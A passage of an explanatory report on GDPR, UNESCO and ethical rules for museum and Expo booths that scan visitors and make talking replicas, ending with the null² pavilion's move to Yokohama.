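The context in which the controllers collected the data counts against the studio. Marta dealt with one museum, which told her that the show would last six months. Her reasonable expectations matter under Recital 50, and she would expect the use of her data to end with the show.

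The nature of the data also weighs against reuse. Article 6(4) specifically mentions special categories of data, which the scan may contain. Even if it doesn't, a usable copy of a person's body and voice is far more sensitive than a record of a ticket sale.

Marta did not choose the audience at the new venue, where her employer or a former partner might hear her voice recite lines she never approved. A second installation also creates more copies that someone could steal.

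The last factor is safeguards, and the article gives encryption and pseudonymisation as examples. Encryption protects the files from thieves, but pseudonymisation does little to hide who someone is when the audience can see their face.

The studio should lose on this test. Its case would be stronger if the avatar used only Marta's movements, with someone else's face and voice, although movements can be recognisable too.

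Passing the compatibility test might not be enough, because Marta's data was collected with her consent. The studio could cite Recital 50, under which a compatible use needs no separate legal ground. The EDPB takes the stricter view that consent covers only the purpose the person agreed to, so a new purpose needs new consent or another legal ground that fits better. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), adopted in April for consultation, also distinguishes a compatible purpose from a lawful one. The stricter view makes better sense, because asking Marta to agree to a six-month show would mean little if the studio could extend it by passing a test she never sees.

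The studio therefore has to ask Marta again. If it has no means of reaching her, it can't use the replica.

The museum and the studio could have avoided the problem by planning for a tour and using the original screen to ask Marta to agree to three named venues until a stated date. The new venue would then not have been a new purpose. A clause covering "future venues" would be much weaker, particularly if those venues made their own decisions about the replicas and so became controllers Marta had never heard of.

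### Training a general model, or selling to a sponsor

Suppose the studio instead wants to use Marta's recording to train a speech model that can produce any voice. This has little connection to the exhibition, since the studio would be building a product rather than showing a replica. Marta would not expect this from a museum visit. The data are as sensitive as before. The consequences for her are mixed, because her voice would be one among thousands and the model might never reproduce it, but the studio might be unable to remove it from the model. Removing names from the recordings and limiting who can use the model would help a little. On balance, the new use is incompatible with the original purpose, so the studio needs separate consent.

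EU lawmakers may relax these rules, as developers would like. The Digital Omnibus aims to make AI training easier, and noyb's *AI* (2026) condemns the member states' version as "digital expropriation". If that version becomes law, a studio might have a stronger claim to train on visitors' speech without their consent.

A sale to a sponsor fails on nearly every factor. The sponsor's advertising has no real link to an exhibition, and Marta trusted a museum, not a drinks company. Her replica might promote something she dislikes. A contract restricting the sponsor would reduce the harm, but she still could not have expected the sale. The sponsor would also be a separate controller and would need its own legal ground.

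Adding "and our partners" to the consent screen would probably not make the sale lawful. In C-317/25, the French broadcaster Canal+ had sent electronic advertising to about 3.9 million people whose internet providers had obtained consent to share their details with "partners". On 17 September 2026 Advocate General Dean Spielmann, who advises the CJEU, proposed that such consent is too vague. As DataAgenda reports, he thinks a person must be able to identify the controller, or at least read a description precise enough to expect contact from that company. In his view, a company that was not identifiable must obtain consent itself, and an unsubscribe link in its first message comes too late. His opinion does not bind the court. The case concerns marketing messages, but "partners" is just as vague when a person is consenting to share her voice.

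### How long each layer may stay

Article 5(1)(e) lets controllers keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The show closed six months before the studio made its request, so the studio should no longer have had the replica unless another purpose justified keeping it.

The GDPR's limit on how long personal data may be kept applies to each copy separately. In the Digi case, the company copied customer records into a test database to fix a technical fault, then left the database in place for nearly 18 months. The CJEU did not object in principle to the copying but held that a company may not keep such a database for longer than the tests and corrections require. Scanning booths produce similar copies, such as the scans a technician saved while adjusting the cameras.

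Applied to the four layers of data, the rule gives different dates for different files.

| Layer | When the museum and studio should delete it | What may justify keeping it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capture | Once the replica works and Marta has accepted it, usually within days | A voice system that uses the recording every time it speaks |
| Template or embedding | Once the software no longer needs it to build or run the replica | A voice system that reads the embedding for each new sentence, until the show closes |
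| Trained model or avatar | When the show closes | Marta's separate consent to a later venue |
| Output | When the show closes, for gallery videos and audio | A valid art, research or archiving exemption |

The museum must tell Marta these retention periods, or how it will decide them, when it collects the data. The phrase "as long as necessary" only repeats the rule in Article 5.

An organisation can anonymise data instead of deleting them, because the storage limit covers only data that identify people. The museum could keep the average height of its visitors for ever, but not an avatar with only the name removed. Anonymising a copy while keeping the original does not contribute to storage limitation, according to the EDPB's 2026 draft on anonymisation.

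### When a visitor withdraws

Marta may withdraw her consent at any time under Article 7(3), and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. The EDPB gives the example of a music festival that breaks this rule by collecting consent with one click on its ticket site but making people phone a call centre in office hours to withdraw it. If Marta agreed on a touchscreen, she should be able to withdraw on the same kind of screen, and once the booth has gone she will need a web link that still works. She must not lose out by withdrawing. If the museum cancelled her membership discount because she withdrew, her consent would have been invalid from the start.

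When Marta withdraws consent, the controllers must delete the data they held on that basis, unless another purpose with its own legal ground justifies keeping it. Article 17 also gives her the right to demand that they erase data they no longer need or processed unlawfully. They normally have one month to respond. Both obligations apply to all four layers.

Withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, so the museum did nothing wrong by showing Marta's replica last week. But storing a video or playing it again is also processing, so the museum now has to take the replica off the screen and delete the saved clips. If a video shows 20 replicas, the museum could cut or blur Marta's and keep the rest.

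Some copies will already be outside the museum. Article 19 requires the controllers to tell everyone to whom they disclosed the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and to tell Marta who those recipients are if she asks. If the museum published a clip online, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that she wants copies and links removed. These duties do not remove a clip from the phone of a visitor who filmed the gallery screen. Withdrawing consent does not require Marta to give up the copy that the museum gave her.

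Suppliers may cause the most trouble. According to the EDPB's draft, a voice company that works on the museum's instructions has to treat coded files as personal data if they are personal data for the museum, so it can't refuse to delete them on the ground that it doesn't know who Marta is. But some suppliers keep voice data for their own purposes, as the first section described. A museum that promises complete deletion needs a contract that rules this out. If a supplier has trained a shared model on Marta's speech, removing her from the model may not be technically possible, whatever the contract says.

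### Planning before the booth opens

Under the GDPR, controllers should deal with these problems before the first visitor arrives. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written study of risks and remedies, when processing is likely to create a high risk, particularly if it uses new technology. Large-scale use of special-category data is one of the article's examples. Guidelines that EU regulators adopted in 2017 list nine warning signs, any two of which usually mean a DPIA is required. A voice-cloning booth is an innovative use of technology and may collect sensitive data. If families visit, it will also scan children, whom the guidelines class as vulnerable. The museum and the studio would be unwise to open it without a DPIA.

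The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people, and set out measures against them. For Marta, one risk is that a thief uses her clone to phone her mother. The EDPB's research guidelines advise controllers to consider relatives and friends as well as participants, and to include stigma and damage to reputation among the risks, along with lost confidentiality. That advice suits a booth equally well. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the controllers must consult the regulator before they start. The studio should also have reopened the assessment a year later, because the plan to move the replicas to a new venue changed the risks.

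Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. Data protection by design means building the rules into the system. For example, the booth could give each visitor a single code that links all of their files, so that one command deletes every layer, and it could stamp each file with an expiry date. Data protection by default means that the least intrusive setting applies unless the visitor changes it. The article specifically forbids making personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people by default, so Marta's replica should stay private until she chooses to show it on a gallery screen.

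### The art exemption

A studio may argue that the replicas are art. Article 85 requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and lets them exempt artistic expression from most of the GDPR where that is necessary, so whether and how far the studio is exempt depends on national law. Article 17(3)(a) applies throughout the EU and lets a controller refuse erasure where keeping the data is necessary for freedom of expression.

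There is a serious argument for using these rules. Painters and street photographers have long depicted people without asking them to sign a form. If a thousand visitors contributed to one collective work and each could withdraw at any time, the artist could never call it finished. A work criticising surveillance might depend on scanning people who did not expect it.

The studio would have difficulty showing that it needs the exemption for artistic expression. The booth's visitors are private individuals who stand in front of the camera by arrangement, so the artist can easily ask for their consent. A studio that wants thousands of voice clones for a touring attraction also looks more like a business than a portraitist. The exemption protects expression, which does not require keeping raw scans after the work is complete. The studio would have a reasonable claim to keep a film of the finished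 installation with Marta in it, but a weak claim to keep a clone that can produce new speech in her voice.

### The research and archiving exemptions

Under Article 5(1)(b), further use of data for scientific research counts as compatible with the original purpose, and Article 5(1)(e) allows data to be stored longer for research. Article 89 makes both depend on safeguards and lets national law restrict some rights, including access and objection. A studio could cite Recital 159 in its favour, because it defines research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work.

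The EDPB's draft guidelines list six factors for judging whether research is genuine: a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiable and shared results, independence, the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to contribute something new. Research that meets all six is presumed to be genuine. In one of the board's examples, a retailer that studies its own customers to improve its marketing fails this test. A studio that analyses visitors' scans to make its next booth more popular would probably fail too, but a museum that works with a university on a published, ethically reviewed study of how people react to their replicas could well qualify.

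The museum is still bound by its promise to Marta even if the study is genuine. The presumption covers only the purpose, so the researchers still need a legal ground, and the old consent may not cover the new study. The guidelines rule out storing data for unspecified research. Under them, researchers should use anonymous data if these will do, and pseudonymised data if not. For biometric data, the guidelines suggest ethical approval and strict access controls, among other measures. The researchers may refuse erasure only if it would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. That is hard to claim when Marta is one of several thousand participants. If they expect to refuse, they should say so at the outset.

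Archiving in the public interest has similar privileges, but Recital 158 reserves it for bodies with a legal obligation to acquire and preserve records of enduring value. A national archive or a museum with a statutory duty to collect might qualify, but a design studio would not.

### The consent screen

A lawful screen for the booth would name the museum and the studio, say what the machine collects and when each file will disappear, and show the link for withdrawing. Below that it would offer separate choices, none of them ticked in advance:

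1. I consent to a scan of my body, which may reveal information about my health, so that the museum and the studio can make my replica.
2. I consent to a 30-second recording of my voice, so that my replica can speak in it. (Without this, the replica uses a stock voice.)
3. I consent to the museum showing my replica to other visitors until the closing date on this screen.
4. I consent to the studio keeping my replica after that date and showing it at the venue named here, until the second date shown.
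5. The studio may email me to ask about other venues, and will use my address for nothing else.
6. I consent to the studio training its speech model on my recording. The studio may be unable to remove my voice from the model afterwards.
7. I consent to the named university using my scan in the study described here.

The museum can require only the first choice before it makes a replica. Body and voice have separate boxes because a replica can be made without a voice. The screen has no box for sponsors. A museum that wanted one would have to name the sponsor and explain what it planned to do with the visitor's likeness.

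## UNESCO's recommendation and the ethics of agreeing to be copied

A museum that used the consent screen above would probably comply with the GDPR. But the GDPR rarely applies to a pavilion in Osaka, and it has few rules about what a replica may say or do in front of other people. Ethical standards address some of what the GDPR leaves out. The most widely adopted comes from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

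### What force UNESCO's text has

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out a standard that the agency's 193 member states adopted in November 2021. It recommends that governments apply it "on a voluntary basis", through laws or other means. It also offers guidance to everyone involved in an AI system, so a museum, a design studio and a voice supplier can follow it without waiting for their governments. Ignoring it is not itself illegal, and Marta, the visitor in the invented example, could not sue the museum under it.

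Lawmakers may still borrow from a text like UNESCO's Recommendation. It at least partly inspired the AI Act, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. Japan is a member of UNESCO, so the Recommendation is also addressed to the government that hosted the Expo. The Recommendation covers AI systems up to their termination, including replicas that stay on a server after a show closes.

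### What the Recommendation asks of a venue

Paragraph 25 of UNESCO's recommendation limits every process in an AI system's life cycle to what is necessary for a legitimate aim, and paragraph 26 applies a similar test to the choice to use AI. Under the GDPR, the museum has to justify the data it collects to make a replica, and under UNESCO's text it also has to justify making the replica. If the aim is to explain the exhibits, a recorded guide might do just as well. If the aim is to let visitors experience being copied, the museum has a good case for copying them, but not for cloning a visitor's voice if the avatar only dances.

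The method must also rest on rigorous scientific foundations. This counts against an exhibit that reads emotions from faces, since a visitor may smile out of politeness. A human should make the final choice when a decision is difficult to reverse. The recommendation was probably not written with museums in mind, but putting a voice clone online is difficult to reverse, so a member of staff should approve it.

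UNESCO's recommendation is fairly weak on consent. Paragraph 33 calls for a legitimate aim and a valid legal basis, which can include informed consent. Under paragraph 76, people whose data go into training sets should be asked for consent only "when required by law". The firmest wording, in paragraph 123, concerns health care. A venue in a country with no consent rule could therefore scan visitors without asking and still follow paragraphs 33 and 76. But copying people without asking, to amuse strangers, would fairly clearly conflict with paragraph 15, under which AI systems should never objectify the people who interact with them.

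UNESCO's recommendation treats more data as sensitive than the GDPR does. Paragraph 74 lists biometric data, along with genetic and health data, among those whose disclosure may cause exceptional damage, and it asks governments to ensure their full security. The listing applies whatever the data are used for. A speaker embedding used only to make an avatar talk probably falls outside Article 9 of the GDPR, but it fits UNESCO's list.

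The GDPR protects Marta better against reuse of her data than the Recommendation, which has no general rule against using data for an incompatible purpose. Paragraph 77 encourages companies to share the data they collect, "as appropriate", for research, innovation or public benefit. A studio could quote that line to defend training a speech model on visitors' recordings, but the quotation would be selective, because paragraph 33 refers to international data protection principles and, under paragraph 140, the text is to be read as a whole. School groups have a clearer safeguard in paragraph 104, which rules out the misuse, including for commercial purposes, of data that learners provide in order to acquire knowledge.

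Under paragraph 73 of UNESCO's recommendation, governments should ensure that people can access and erase their personal data "in AI systems", except in certain circumstances. Read literally, this covers a trained voice model as well as the recordings used to train it. But UNESCO sets no deadline for erasure, while the GDPR normally allows a month.

Paragraph 120 may matter most to a touring exhibition. It recommends that AI developers from countries with ethical standards respect those standards when they export their systems to countries without any. If a Danish studio sells its booth to a venue abroad that then runs it independently, the GDPR would usually not apply to the venue's scans. Under paragraph 120, however, the studio should supply the consent screen and the deletion system with the machine.

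### The Ethical Impact Assessment

The Recommendation also asks governments to introduce impact assessments, and UNESCO has published a questionnaire for this purpose, the *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023). It is mainly for officials who buy AI systems, such as staff at a city museum commissioning a booth, although companies can use it too.

The first part tests whether the project should go ahead. The team has to say whether it considered options without AI, whether anyone could adapt the system for mass surveillance, and how it will consult the people affected, including those with the least power to influence the tool. The second part covers UNESCO's principles one at a time. For each one, the team answers a set of questions and then grades the good and bad effects it expects.

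If the museum assessed the possible theft of Marta's voice clone, it would grade how serious, widespread and likely the harm is, and how far anybody could remedy it. It would probably rate the harm "serious" and the chance of a remedy "very low", because nobody can take back a stolen voice. The team must then describe the extreme cases in which it would stop the system immediately.

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) covers the risks of handling personal data. In UNESCO's questionnaire, a privacy impact assessment is one item in the privacy section, which also covers how long the team will keep the data, whether it will delete them securely, whether people actively consent and whether the system links databases. Other sections cover matters a DPIA would normally leave out, such as the environment, the make-up of the design team and whether the system replaces human workers.

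UNESCO encourages government bodies to publish their completed assessments, whereas the GDPR does not require controllers to publish a DPIA. But a museum must consult the regulator if its DPIA shows a high remaining risk, and UNESCO's questionnaire creates no such duty. A small gallery with limited time should probably do the DPIA properly and add two of UNESCO's questions: whether it needs AI at all, and who has the least say.

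### Facial expressions and the neurotechnology recommendation

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a second recommendation in Samarkand, on the ethics of neurotechnology. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that countries can base national policies on. Most of it concerns devices that measure or influence the nervous system, such as brain implants and headbands that record brain activity. But it also covers data from outside the nervous system that can be used to infer mental states, including emotions.

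A January 2026 brochure from the Canadian, German and British national commissions for UNESCO gives eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance as examples. A museum that lends visitors headsets with eye tracking may therefore hold such data. The brochure does not mention facial expressions, but UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024) named facial emotion recognition, voice analysis and gait analysis as technologies that raise similar ethical issues "when used to infer mental states".

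The recommendation therefore very probably covers facial expressions when an exhibit uses them to guess a visitor's mood. It is less clear whether it also covers them merely because somebody could use them that way. That wider reading would include the numbers that make an avatar smile and almost any video of a face, so the draft's narrower wording makes more sense.

For a mood-reading exhibit, this standard is higher than the GDPR's, which does not normally treat an emotion label as special-category data. The AI Act classes emotion recognition systems as high-risk, which brings duties beyond telling visitors, but it leaves permission to the GDPR. According to slides by Dafna Feinholz of UNESCO, published by the French medical research institute Inserm (2026), the draft treated data allowing inferences about mental states as sensitive. Among other measures, the brochure advises governments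 to require an explicit opt-in or another legal basis before anyone collects or shares such data. It also asks them to address closed-loop environments, which respond to a person's own signals. For example, a room might change its music to suit the mood in a visitor's face.

Inside Privacy suggests that regulators could cite the neurotechnology recommendation as persuasive authority when they enforce the GDPR. That could help a visitor argue that a secret mood log was unfair, but it would not make the log special-category data.

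### Five conditions for copying a person

UNESCO's texts deal with AI and data in general, but in 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed conditions for copying a person. They define "digital duplicates" as "partial, at least semi-autonomous, digital recreations of real people". A replica that answers visitors through a language model fits this definition, but an avatar that only repeats a recorded dance does not, because it does nothing on its own.

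Danaher and Nyholm wanted conditions that most people could accept, whatever their moral theory. If a replica meets all five, making and using it is permissible, though it may still be a bad idea. A replica that fails one could also be permissible, since they leave room for other sufficient sets of conditions.

The first is informed consent, both to making the replica and to its continued use. Marta must know who is copying her and why, and she can withdraw at any time. She should also be able to see and talk to the replica before anyone else does, and veto it if she dislikes it. The GDPR gives her no explicit right to this preview, but a booth could easily offer one.

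Second, the replica must have some positive value, though harmless amusement is enough. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) applies the five conditions to replicas of Holocaust survivors and questions whether this bar should be so low, given the environmental cost of AI and the working conditions of the people who prepare its data. On this view, a booth that makes thousands of replicas that nobody looks at again would be hard to defend.

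The transparency condition protects the people who meet the replica by requiring that they know they are not talking to Marta. UNESCO's 2021 text adds that they should be able to refuse and ask for a human instead, so the gallery needs a clear label and a guide nearby. People who hear a clip online won't see the label, so the museum should also mark the audio itself.

The venue must also take appropriate steps to reduce the risks. Danaher and Nyholm suspect this is the hardest condition to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy. On the podcast Pondering AI, Danaher declined the chance to have himself copied and stressed how hard it is to control a replica after its release. By default, Danaher and Nyholm place the burden on whoever has the most control over the replica's effects. At the booth, the museum and the studio have the most control. They can keep the voice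 model on their own system and give Marta a video instead of a working clone.

Finally, the replica must not stand in for the real person where people are entitled to the real person. A replica that describes paintings to strangers meets this condition because they had no right to meet the person it copies. The museum would violate it by inviting Marta's friends to an evening with her and presenting the replica instead.

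A later paper by Hurshman, Voinea, Nyholm and 20 others works towards an international consensus on such replicas. *Beyond Deepfakes* (2025) lists uses including education, grief support, medical decision-making and the continuation of creative projects. People copied for those uses would usually have thought about it beforehand. Visitors to a booth may have come for the paintings and have a queue behind them, so the consent condition is harder to meet than it looks.

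### Agreeing to words that nobody has written yet

To give informed consent, people need some idea of what they are agreeing to. If a language model writes the replica's answers, neither Marta nor the studio knows what it will tell visitors. It might give wrong directions or offer an opinion on a war in her voice. Kozlovski and Makhortykh raise the more radical possibility that nobody can truly consent to being copied, just as nobody can truly consent to being a slave.

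People can validly agree to things whose outcome they can't foresee. A patient does not know how an operation will go, and an interviewee does not know which sentence will become the headline. They need to understand the range of possible outcomes and how bad the worst would be. Slavery is impossible to agree to largely because the slave cannot leave, so the comparison with slavery is weak while Marta can withdraw. It becomes stronger if the studio keeps the clone for good or loses control of it.

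The museum can also limit the possible outcomes. Kozlovski and Makhortykh describe Dimensions in Testimony, a project of the Shoah Foundation, which collects Holocaust survivors' accounts. The project recorded the survivor Pinchas Gutter answering a long list of questions. When a visitor asks something, software plays the closest recorded answer, so the replica cannot produce testimony that Gutter did not give. Speech recognition errors can still cause it to play an answer that does not fit, and it may have no answer to an unexpected question.

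There is no time to record a visitor like this in a booth, but the studio could write a fixed set of lines about the exhibits and let Marta hear them before she agrees. Her consent to that replica would be sound. Her consent to a replica that improvises would be much weaker, because she could hear ten of its answers and still have little idea what it would say later. The museum would have to restrict its topics, check what it says and switch it off if it strays. The museum should also take responsibility for its mistakes. Paragraph 35 of the 2021 Recommendation asks governments to ensure that a person or an existing legal entity is always responsible for an AI system, and it would be unfair to make Marta that person because she ticked a box.

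### Replicas that outlast the person's agreement

Marta might be 25 when she agrees and 45 when her replica is still greeting visitors. By then she may have changed her mind about what it says, or no longer want strangers to know her. Because the replica answers questions in the present tense, it suggests to listeners that this is what Marta thinks now. People who sat for painted portraits accepted something similar, but a portrait does not answer questions, and few would say it needs fresh permission every ten years.

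Danaher and Nyholm argue that a person must keep consenting for as long as their replica exists, and that a changed form or use needs fresh consent. This works only while the person is alive, because the dead cannot withdraw consent. The GDPR does not protect the dead either, though national law may.

Danaher and Nyholm think that anyone who replicates a dead person should normally have asked for that person's permission while they were alive. If nobody asked, the maker should wait, because the dead person's interest in their likeness fades with time. They point to copyright, which often lasts about 70 years after death, but do not insist on that number. They say there may be exceptions, such as research on public figures. Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask whether the next of kin may consent instead, and what should happen if relatives use the replica to promote a political cause that the dead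 person opposed.

Relatives have interests of their own. Marta's children might treasure the replica, or be horrified to come across it in a gallery. A sensible rule would let them stop the replica but not put it to new uses that she never agreed to. However, the museum cannot rely on relatives to get in touch, and would probably never learn that she had died. An expiry date works even if nobody reports the death, so the booth should delete replicas on a set date by default, and ask anyone who wants theirs to last longer what should happen to it after they die.

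### People who never stepped into the booth

Marta's replica may reveal private information about people who never gave consent. If she mentioned her sister's divorce while chatting to it, the replica could repeat this to a stranger. Danaher and Nyholm require consent only from the person copied, and rely on their conditions on transparency and risk to protect everyone else.

People talk and write about their families all the time, and requiring the consent of everyone they mention would make autobiography impossible. But an author chooses each sentence and can leave out the divorce, whereas a replica may answer whatever a stranger asks. The sister also has rights under the GDPR if the museum stores identifiable facts about her, but she is unlikely to use them because she does not know that the profile exists.

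The museum should therefore keep other people out of the profile. It can ask visitors not to discuss them, filter out names and private details before saving anything, and stop the replica from answering questions about relatives. These measures take little away from an exhibition, where nobody needs to hear about a visitor's family, but they would take much more away from a replica made for a grieving family, where the purpose is to preserve shared memories.

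### Dynamic consent

Dynamic consent, which a person can review and change over time, may answer some of these objections. Medical researchers developed the idea for biobanks, which store samples for years and use them in studies that donors could not have foreseen.

For Marta, it could be a private web page showing where her replica is running and what it has recently said. She could switch off its voice but keep the avatar, approve a new venue, or decide what should happen after her death. The studio would have to ask her before any new use and treat silence as a refusal. The GDPR already lets her withdraw her consent, but she might not think to do so if she doesn't know what the replica is doing.

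This works well for a person who changes her mind. It helps less with unpredictable speech, because she would see a bad answer only after others had heard it. It doesn't help Marta's sister, and no setting on the page can recall a copy that has left the system. The studio would also have to keep Marta's contact details and a link between her and her files for years, when it might otherwise have deleted them. If the studio went bankrupt, the page could vanish while a supplier still had the replica.

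Dynamic consent is worth that trouble for replicas that people want to keep for years. For a six-month exhibition, a fixed deletion date is a simpler way to protect visitors, and it works even if they don't read their emails.

### Giving the ethical standards some force

Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* argues that ethical discussion is necessary but not sufficient, and proposes combining Danaher and Nyholm's conditions with enforceable legal rights. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation leaves enforcement to governments, which should ensure that people harmed by AI systems can obtain redress. Governments also monitor their own progress, and a visitor has little to rely on in a country that has not acted on the recommendation.

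A venue can still set binding requirements through its contracts. UNESCO suggests that officials put the questions from its impact assessment to bidders and write the resulting requirements into contracts. A city museum could refuse to buy a booth without a preview, a fixed script and an expiry date, and could then sue a studio that failed to supply them, though Marta normally could not sue under that contract.

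Putting the same promises on the consent screen would protect her. If the screen limits the replica to lines she has heard, she has not consented to one that improvises. In the EU, a museum that let it improvise would be using her voice without valid consent, and she could complain to a regulator.

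## What exhibitions have done with visitors' scans and voices

Pavilions at Expo 2025 in Osaka, which ran from 13 April to 13 October 2025, copied visitors in several ways. One gave them talking replicas, another projected them onto a wall as singers, and a third made avatars from data about their muscles, skin and teeth. The company behind the singers told visitors that it deleted its analysis data immediately, but the talking replicas have outlasted the building that first displayed them.

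### Mirrored Body at the null² pavilion

The talking replicas were part of null², media artist Yoichi Ochiai's mirror-covered pavilion. Visitors made them with a phone app called Mirrored Body, which the company Sustainable Pavilion 2025 developed with the technology firm Macnica. About 600,000 people visited the pavilion and 170,000 used the app, according to Macnica's *Yoichi Ochiai's Expo Pavilion "null²" Announces Next Chapter*.

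Ochiai told Maeda (2025), in *When digital and physical worlds meet*, that people who reserved a place received an email with links to two apps, Mirrored Body and Niantic's 3D scanner, Scaniverse. According to null²'s *Visitor Information and Preparation Guide*, users logged in to Mirrored Body with a Google or Apple account and had to enter at least a name and an age. They could add a photograph of their face, a 3D model of their body and a sample of their voice then or later. To make the 3D model, they had a friend walk around them with a phone or used a scanning tower at the pavilion, where a session could take 45 minutes.

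The app accepted only a selfie for the face photograph. The organisers gave an artistic reason, that the replica should be "you in the mirror", but the rule also made it harder to copy somebody else from an old picture. Visitors could see the show without the app, so taking part was voluntary, which would support the validity of their consent under the GDPR.

Only adults living in Japan or the United States could use the full app. The organisers sent everyone else, including anyone aged 17 or under, to a Lite version that had no generative AI and could not hold a conversation. But Lite could still send a child's face, voice and 3D model to the show, and the guide has no minimum age for Lite and no mention of a parent's permission.

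Lite may also have made the GDPR apply to scans that Europeans made at home. The organisers released it for countries where the main app was unavailable, which suggests that they had people there in mind. This evidence is weak because the guide names no EU country.

The guide warns that replicas linked to the pavilion's system "may appear randomly in the exhibit", in its conversations or visuals, so strangers could encounter them. Visitors apparently could not use a replica in their own session while keeping it out of other people's. Under the GDPR, replicas would have had to stay private by default. Visitors could also film for non-commercial use, and the organisers invited them to post about the show with two hashtags, so a replica could easily end up in a stranger's video.

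The app separated private information from public information. When a visitor talked to her own replica, it drew on the facts she had registered, her past conversations with it and general public information. When other users questioned it through a function called "Talk with other MBs", it drew only on the facts she had chosen to make public and on general public information. A stranger could ask about her family, but the replica was not supposed to repeat what she had told it in private. This is a sensible design that any exhibition with conversational replicas could copy.

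A replica can still make things up. Ochiai told Maeda that his own Mirrored Body sometimes repeats things he has said and sometimes produces things he has never said, and that a listener cannot tell which is which. He expects that people will come to accept both as equally valid. An artist may want to provoke that thought, but a visitor may be upset if their replica gives strangers an invented opinion. Ochiai also wanted visitors to imagine their replicas continuing to talk after the visitors die, and the guide gives no expiry date for the replicas.

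### Replicas that outlived their pavilion

Ochiai designed the null² pavilion to be temporary. His essay *万博を終えて* ("After the Expo", 2026) describes this intention and the funeral ceremony his team held for the pavilion on the closing day. The replicas remained after the building came down.

In April 2026 (Have Good Holiday, *Yoichi Ochiai Announces Next Chapter for null²*, 2026), Ochiai and the two companies announced null²ⁿ, a permanent theatre in the Landmark Tower in Yokohama. Macnica said people who had made a replica at the Expo would be able to "reunite with their alter ego" there. In a Japanese press release in July, *横浜グリーンエクスポの前哨戦！* (2026), Sustainable Pavilion 2025 set the opening for 14 October and promised shows that change in real time with visitors' data.

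The theatre has five areas, two of them built around large LED screens, according to Yoshioka (2026), in *万博閉幕から1年*. It very probably opened on schedule, because the design magazine Casa BRUTUS reported in a November headline that null² had been reborn in Yokohama as a permanent museum theatre.

A reunion a year after the Expo is possible only if somebody has kept the replicas, or enough data to rebuild them. Some of the files may be on users' own phones. Macnica describes the platform as enabling "self-sovereign ID management", which usually means that people control their own digital identity. But according to Sustainable Pavilion 2025's App Store listing for *Mirrored Body*, the app may collect contact details, identifiers, user content and health and fitness data, all linked to the user's identity. According to the update notes, the developer has removed the functions for entering the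 pavilion and for linking to the Expo's digital wallet, but the app itself continues.

According to the July announcement, "data" generated by the theatre on Yokohama's waterfront will also pass to null⁴, an outdoor work planned for the international horticultural expo that opens in the city on 19 March 2027. Sustainable Pavilion 2025 runs the theatre, but a separate association centred on Ochiai is planning null⁴. The announcement does not specify which data will be transferred or whether the association will receive any replicas.

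The developer had wider plans before the Expo began. TEAMZ's *Sustainable Pavilion 2025*, a profile written for a technology conference, describes Mirrored Body as a foundation for digital identity that the company would try out at null². Once many visitors had used it, the company planned to find business partners in various industries and build services with them. Visitors who scanned themselves for an art show would not necessarily have known that they were also helping to test a product.

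### Testing the move to Yokohama

The GDPR probably does not apply to a theatre in Yokohama, but its compatibility test is still a good way to examine the move. The test is whether a new use is close enough to the purpose people were first given. It starts with what the app's users agreed to in 2025. The visitor guide, the App Store listing and the announcements about Yokohama do not include those terms, and the listing only points to a privacy policy held elsewhere. If the original terms clearly covered later venues, the theatre is not a new purpose. Without the text of those terms, the test has to rely on what the organisers said in public.

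On that basis the developers have a decent case for the reunion itself. The artist, the company and the app are the same, and the show is similar. A user who buys a ticket, opens the app and looks for her replica has in effect chosen the new use, and the app could confirm this with one new question. The campaign to move the pavilion also showed demand for the work to continue, raising about 281.5 million yen from 15,821 people. But there were fewer than a tenth as many donors as app users, and donating did not give permission to reuse anyone's voice.

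Using the replicas of people who never visit Yokohama is harder to defend. These people signed up at an event that had a closing date and a producer who talked about farewells. Their data include faces, voices and bodies. The companies have not announced whether the new theatre inserts replicas at random, as null² did. If it does, a paying audience could encounter the replica of someone who has forgotten that it exists. One could argue that Mirrored Body is an account like any other, and that people expect an online account to last until they close it. This partly justifies storing the files, but not using them in performances. Showing the replicas to a new audience should fail the test unless their owners agree again, and building services on them with outside businesses should fail even more clearly.

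The developer could settle most of this with one message to all 170,000 users, asking whether to keep their replica, delete it or use it in the new show, and treating silence as a request to delete. Some people would lose a replica they might have liked to see again, but that seems a smaller harm than keeping or reusing replicas without permission.

Japan's main data protection law, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, raises much the same question. In principle, a company needs a person's prior consent to use their information outside the purpose it has specified or to give their data to a third party, as Atsuo Kishimoto of Osaka University explained in *大阪・関西万博における責任あるデータ利活用の試みとしての“VPIA”* (岸本, 2025). A new venue probably falls within the app's stated purpose if that purpose was to operate the Mirrored Body service, but probably not if it was to run an exhibit at the Expo.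 Giving replicas to the association behind null⁴ would count as giving data to a third party, which would normally need consent whatever the first purpose was.

Japanese companies tend to obtain that consent with a button under a long privacy policy. Kishimoto doubts that this consent is valid. He argues that people press the button because they trust the company not to have written anything strange, or because they have no alternative.

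Expo 2027 Yokohama, a later horticultural expo, at least tells people in advance that a successor may receive their data. Its *Privacy Policy for Users* (2025) allows the association that runs the expo to pass personal information to a "legacy successor organization" without asking again. But the clause identifies the successor only as a body that the association will designate, which is too vague to support the transfer of a voice or a face. Nothing suggests that the clause covers Mirrored Body, whose developer is a different organisation.

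### Singing avatars at the NTT pavilion

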